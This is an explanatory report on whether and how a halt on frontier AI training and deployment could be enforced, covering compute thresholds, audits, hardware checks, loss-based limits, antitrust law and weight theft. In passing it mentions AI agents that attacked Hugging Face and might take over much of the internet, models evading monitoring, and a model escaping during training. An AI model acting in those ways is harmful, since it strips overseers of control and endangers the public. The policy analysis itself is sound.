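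Limited release doesn't restrict how a company uses a model to build the next one, however carefully the company chooses its partners. Restricting that use requires a limit on development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each company adopt limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

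Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the limit and still use that training to make its model much better at AI research. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, which would have to cover what a model can do after all its training, even if the company never intends to release it.

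## Could a halt on AI development be enforced, and what would leak past it?

Anyone can check whether a company has stopped offering a model by trying to use it. Checking whether a company has stopped training one is much harder, because training happens out of public view on private computers. An enforcer would have to rely on indirect signs, such as the chips a company owns, the power they draw, the work its staff are doing and its records.

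Large training runs are at least hard to hide. The table gives rough figures for a 30-day run on chips like Nvidia's H100, assuming each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 9,600 | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
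| 10²⁷ | 960,000 | 1,350 megawatts |

The largest run would use about as much electricity as a big nuclear reactor produces, and satellites could photograph its buildings and power lines. The smallest run would fit in an ordinary data centre. A company would need far fewer chips if it had newer ones or were willing to wait four months.

### Strong models from smaller runs

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms,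 and expected it to speed up as AI does more of the research on them.

This makes a halt harder to enforce. Some plans for an international agreement assume inspectors can watch every group of computers large enough to train a dangerous model. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) suggested that this assumption may already be failing. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most", so the strongest models, such as Mythos 5, may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

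Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'. Sacks objects that the lower figure could burden small developers and help richer ones. Limiting the rule to large developers would answer much of that objection. But a lower threshold also gives inspectors more sites to watch, because far more sites have 10,000 chips than have a million.

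### How inspectors could check

Enforcement could start with a company's own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, recording the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the model involved and the person or account that started the job. The company would then convert the different chips to a common unit, separate work that improves capabilities from everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, a company keeps selling its products but cuts capabilities research from 66 per cent of its computing power before a slowdown to 20 per cent during it, when 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

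Dean and Larsen think this basic version would be too easy to cheat. For example, a company could label a training job as work for a customer, and it may have promised some customers not to keep the data that would show what the job was. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to evade them.

A company that can conceal the work of 6 per cent of its chips could still hide a serious project. If it has a million H100s, it could secretly use 60,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 48 days or one of 10²⁵ in five days.

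Inspectors would also need to visit data centres to check that the database covers every chip. They could count the chips, compare the number with the manufacturer's sales records and read the electricity meters. If the company's records show idle chips while the meter shows full power, the company would have to explain the mismatch. But inspectors can't tell from a meter whether chips are training a model or serving customers. They might also miss chips that the company keeps at a secret site or rents abroad under another name.

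Chip makers could build some of the checking into the hardware. A chip could send signed reports of how heavily it is being used, and an inspector could estimate its location by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Location checks would help inspectors find smuggled chips, but would not show what the chips were doing. Chips already sold may also lack the necessary features.

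Another measure would limit how quickly large groups of chips can exchange data. Pretraining needs constant, fast exchange among thousands of chips, whereas answering a customer's query needs only a few. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict this way because it uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. A network limit might therefore stop pretraining without preventing much of the later training.

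Employees can report violations that can't be detected from the hardware, such as a training run labelled as a customer service job. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It would clearly protect someone who reported a broken halt only if the law, or the framework the company publishes under it, required that halt. A company could also confine a secret run to a few loyal people, and fewer employees need to know about it as AI agents take over more of the research.

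Companies would find it harder to hide their work from resident auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Auditors could ask why a computing job is running and read the records behind it. But they can inspect only the companies that admit them, and Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence from one published assessment. To enforce a halt, auditors would have to be free to report everything to someone with the power to act.

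### Progress without large training runs

Even perfect records of computing power would not show improvements in methods, which researchers can develop on paper and test on small models. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts its capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power. If better methods then made each chip three times as productive within a year, that 20 per cent would do as much as 60 per cent did before, and the company would be back to about nine-tenths of its old pace.

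A halt on training would also leave finished models in use, and a company could use them to design its next model. A halt meant to prevent recursive self-improvement therefore has to limit some internal use as well. Chip records can show how many hours a company's agents worked, but not whether they were fixing a customer's software or designing the next model. An auditor would have to read a sample of their work to find out.

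Checking has to be good enough, together with the penalty, to make cheating unprofitable. Let *q* be the probability of catching a violation, *F* the penalty and *G* what the company gains by cheating. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*q* × *F* > *G*

If a secret training run is worth 500 million dollars and the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty has to exceed 1 billion dollars to deter it. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5 billion. California's maximum of 1 million dollars per violation would hardly deter anyone. A fine on the EU's scale would be 600 million dollars for a company with 20 billion in revenue, which would be enough only if the chance of detection were above 83 per cent.

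### Proposals for a joint slowdown

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme called coordinated pausing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how it would work. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They resume when they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The FDA did something similar when it put trials of two Regenxbio therapies on hold after a tumour was found in a patient who had received one of them.

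Also in 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no company paused. Each company might have preferred a general slowdown to a race but feared slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem three years later.

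In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules.

On 28 July, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter initially had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300. Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to Fortune (2026). It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate halt.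 Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

In a September essay, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet. Amodei proposed three steps: resident evaluators; common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries; and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. The essay also argued that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

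In the November sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead asked for legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Six companies signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

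In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could help verify a halt, but the four subjects do not include a limit on training.

### Limits based on prediction

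Pachocki had already written in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The proposal that followed, by Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, comes closest to a joint development halt. Its limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which is an average over a test passage:

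*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the passage, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower loss. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. *Perplexity* is e to the power *L*, which in this case is 2.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would have to reach a milestone before crossing a limit, which could be a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as a drug company does before a trial.

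The measure averages loss over tokens, which is a practical flaw because models divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 42, but one divides it into 60 tokens and the other into 75, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second appears much closer to the limit. Companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead, but they would still need to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data.

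A more basic problem, as Kaplan pointed out, is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

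*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports further examples from Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. That is a serious objection, since faulty training tasks contributed to the 2026 break-ins. Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat, but companies would have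 to agree on several difficult tests instead of one simple number.

### Competition law

A joint halt by AI companies might be illegal in the United States, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the benefits. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

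Courts might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices would lead to dangerous work. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

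The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the halt. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal promise to pause together carries the most legal risk. The risk is in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must all pause. But the things that make a halt credible, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an agreement.

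*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the fear of antitrust lawsuits may already discourage less drastic cooperation than a halt, such as joint safety testing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on what they would allow, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. The cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Competition law is therefore a weak argument against halts in general, though it is a good reason to involve the government.

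### China

A halt in the United States and allied countries would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei cites this as a reason to reject a general pause. He puts cooperation with authoritarian governments last of the three steps because their compliance is so hard to verify. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency, but it would not show whether either country was training a model in secret.

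What one side loses by halting alone depends on the size of its lead and how quickly rivals close it. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and moving at the same speed as American ones. A six-month American halt would use up the whole lead. If half of their progress came from copying American models and methods, and the halt cut that off, the lead would last a year. The objection that rivals would catch up is therefore much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a few weeks of repairs. As with any competitor, it is also weaker if the danger is that a model escapes during training.

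### Who would decide?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position may gain from limits that keep its rivals from catching up, even if its concern is sincere.

Governments can abuse the power too, or use it badly. In the Fable case, officials imposed a halt without publishing a standard or their evidence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI's leaders have suggested an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. Countries would have to agree on who ran it and when it could act. A domestic regulator that publishes its criteria, gives written reasons and allows appeals is more realistic. It could use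 technical measures that companies helped to develop, as long as the companies did not decide whether they had passed.

### Stolen weights and other leaks

Tablets of a halted drug can still reach people, but each tablet can be used only once. Anyone who gets an AI model's file can copy it. Even if the file doesn't leak, the model's answers can help train another model, and knowledge of how to build one can spread.

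There appears to be no publicly known theft of the weights of a current Claude or GPT model. The best-known leaks are older. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and copies spread online within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the file with outsiders, so a complete deployment halt would have prevented the leak.

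More recent reports describe other ways into the companies. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours, through another firm's software. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

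| Case | Way in | What got out | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Mixpanel, a firm that analysed website use | Some customers' names, email addresses and rough locations | Chats, passwords and access keys |
| Google, conviction in January 2026 | An engineer, Linwei Ding | Thousands of pages about AI chips and data-centre software | The charges did not concern model weights |
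| Anthropic, disclosed in February 2026 | About 24,000 fraudulent customer accounts | More than 16 million exchanges with Claude | Weights |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Third-party software | Salary records, internal messages and some customer details | Weights, source code and customers' conversations |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | An engineer's alleged recording device | Not known | OpenAI saw no sign of access to weights |

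None of these cases shows that the companies' weights are safe, because a successful theft might go unnoticed, and a company that noticed one might not announce it. Ding's files could also have helped another company train its own models, even without a copy of Google's.

### Copying, rivals and open weights

The 16 million exchanges are an example of distillation. Anthropic attributed them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A deployment halt closes this route better than any other, because nobody can collect new answers from a model they can't use.

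Rivals can catch up by other means. OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on its methods, and used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to improve six smaller models. If OpenAI had then withdrawn o1, people would still have had R1.

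An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can study it closely, and small companies can run it without depending on a supplier. But a regulator can't recall it, because the developer can delete the original file but not the copies on other people's computers. Users can also remove its safeguards with a little more training. A deployment halt therefore protects the public only if it comes before the developer publishes the weights.

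AI companies disagree about how to handle open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 industry letter on open weights, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In its own statement, Anthropic warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for action against large-scale distillation. It also said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. A rule narrower than a ban could require developers to test for a few catastrophic abilities before publishing a model's weights, and leave weaker models alone.

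### Which leaks does a deployment halt make worse?

| Leak | Halting deployment of a finished model | Halting development before the model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by hackers or insiders | Leaves the weights available to steal | Prevents theft of that model |
| Copying from answers | Prevents new copying | Prevents it for that model |
| New methods | The company can still discover and leak them | Fewer come from that company |
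| Rivals' own research | Continues | Continues |
| Open weights | Works only before publication | Works for that model |

A deployment halt may increase the risk of theft, even though keeping a model internal reduces the number of data centres and partners that hold a copy. When a model is on sale, many criminals and foreign governments can pay for access or use a false name to get it. If the company withdraws the model, stealing the weights may be the only way to use it, and a thief gets a version without the filters. The company's staff also become more attractive targets for bribery or blackmail.

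The risk of theft also accumulates for as long as the model file exists. With a hypothetical 3 per cent chance of theft each year, the chance over five years is about 14 per cent. Strong encryption could make the real risk much lower, but a model in daily internal use has to remain accessible. Halting further training after the model is finished doesn't remove this risk either.

A company that doesn't need a dangerous model could delete the model's weights, or encrypt them and store them offline with the key split among several people. Deleting them might waste more than $100 million of training and destroy evidence that safety researchers need, so offline storage will often be better. The FDA makes a sponsor dispose of unused supplies when it terminates permission for a drug's trials, but the American and European rules on frontier AI have no clear equivalent for an unreleased model.
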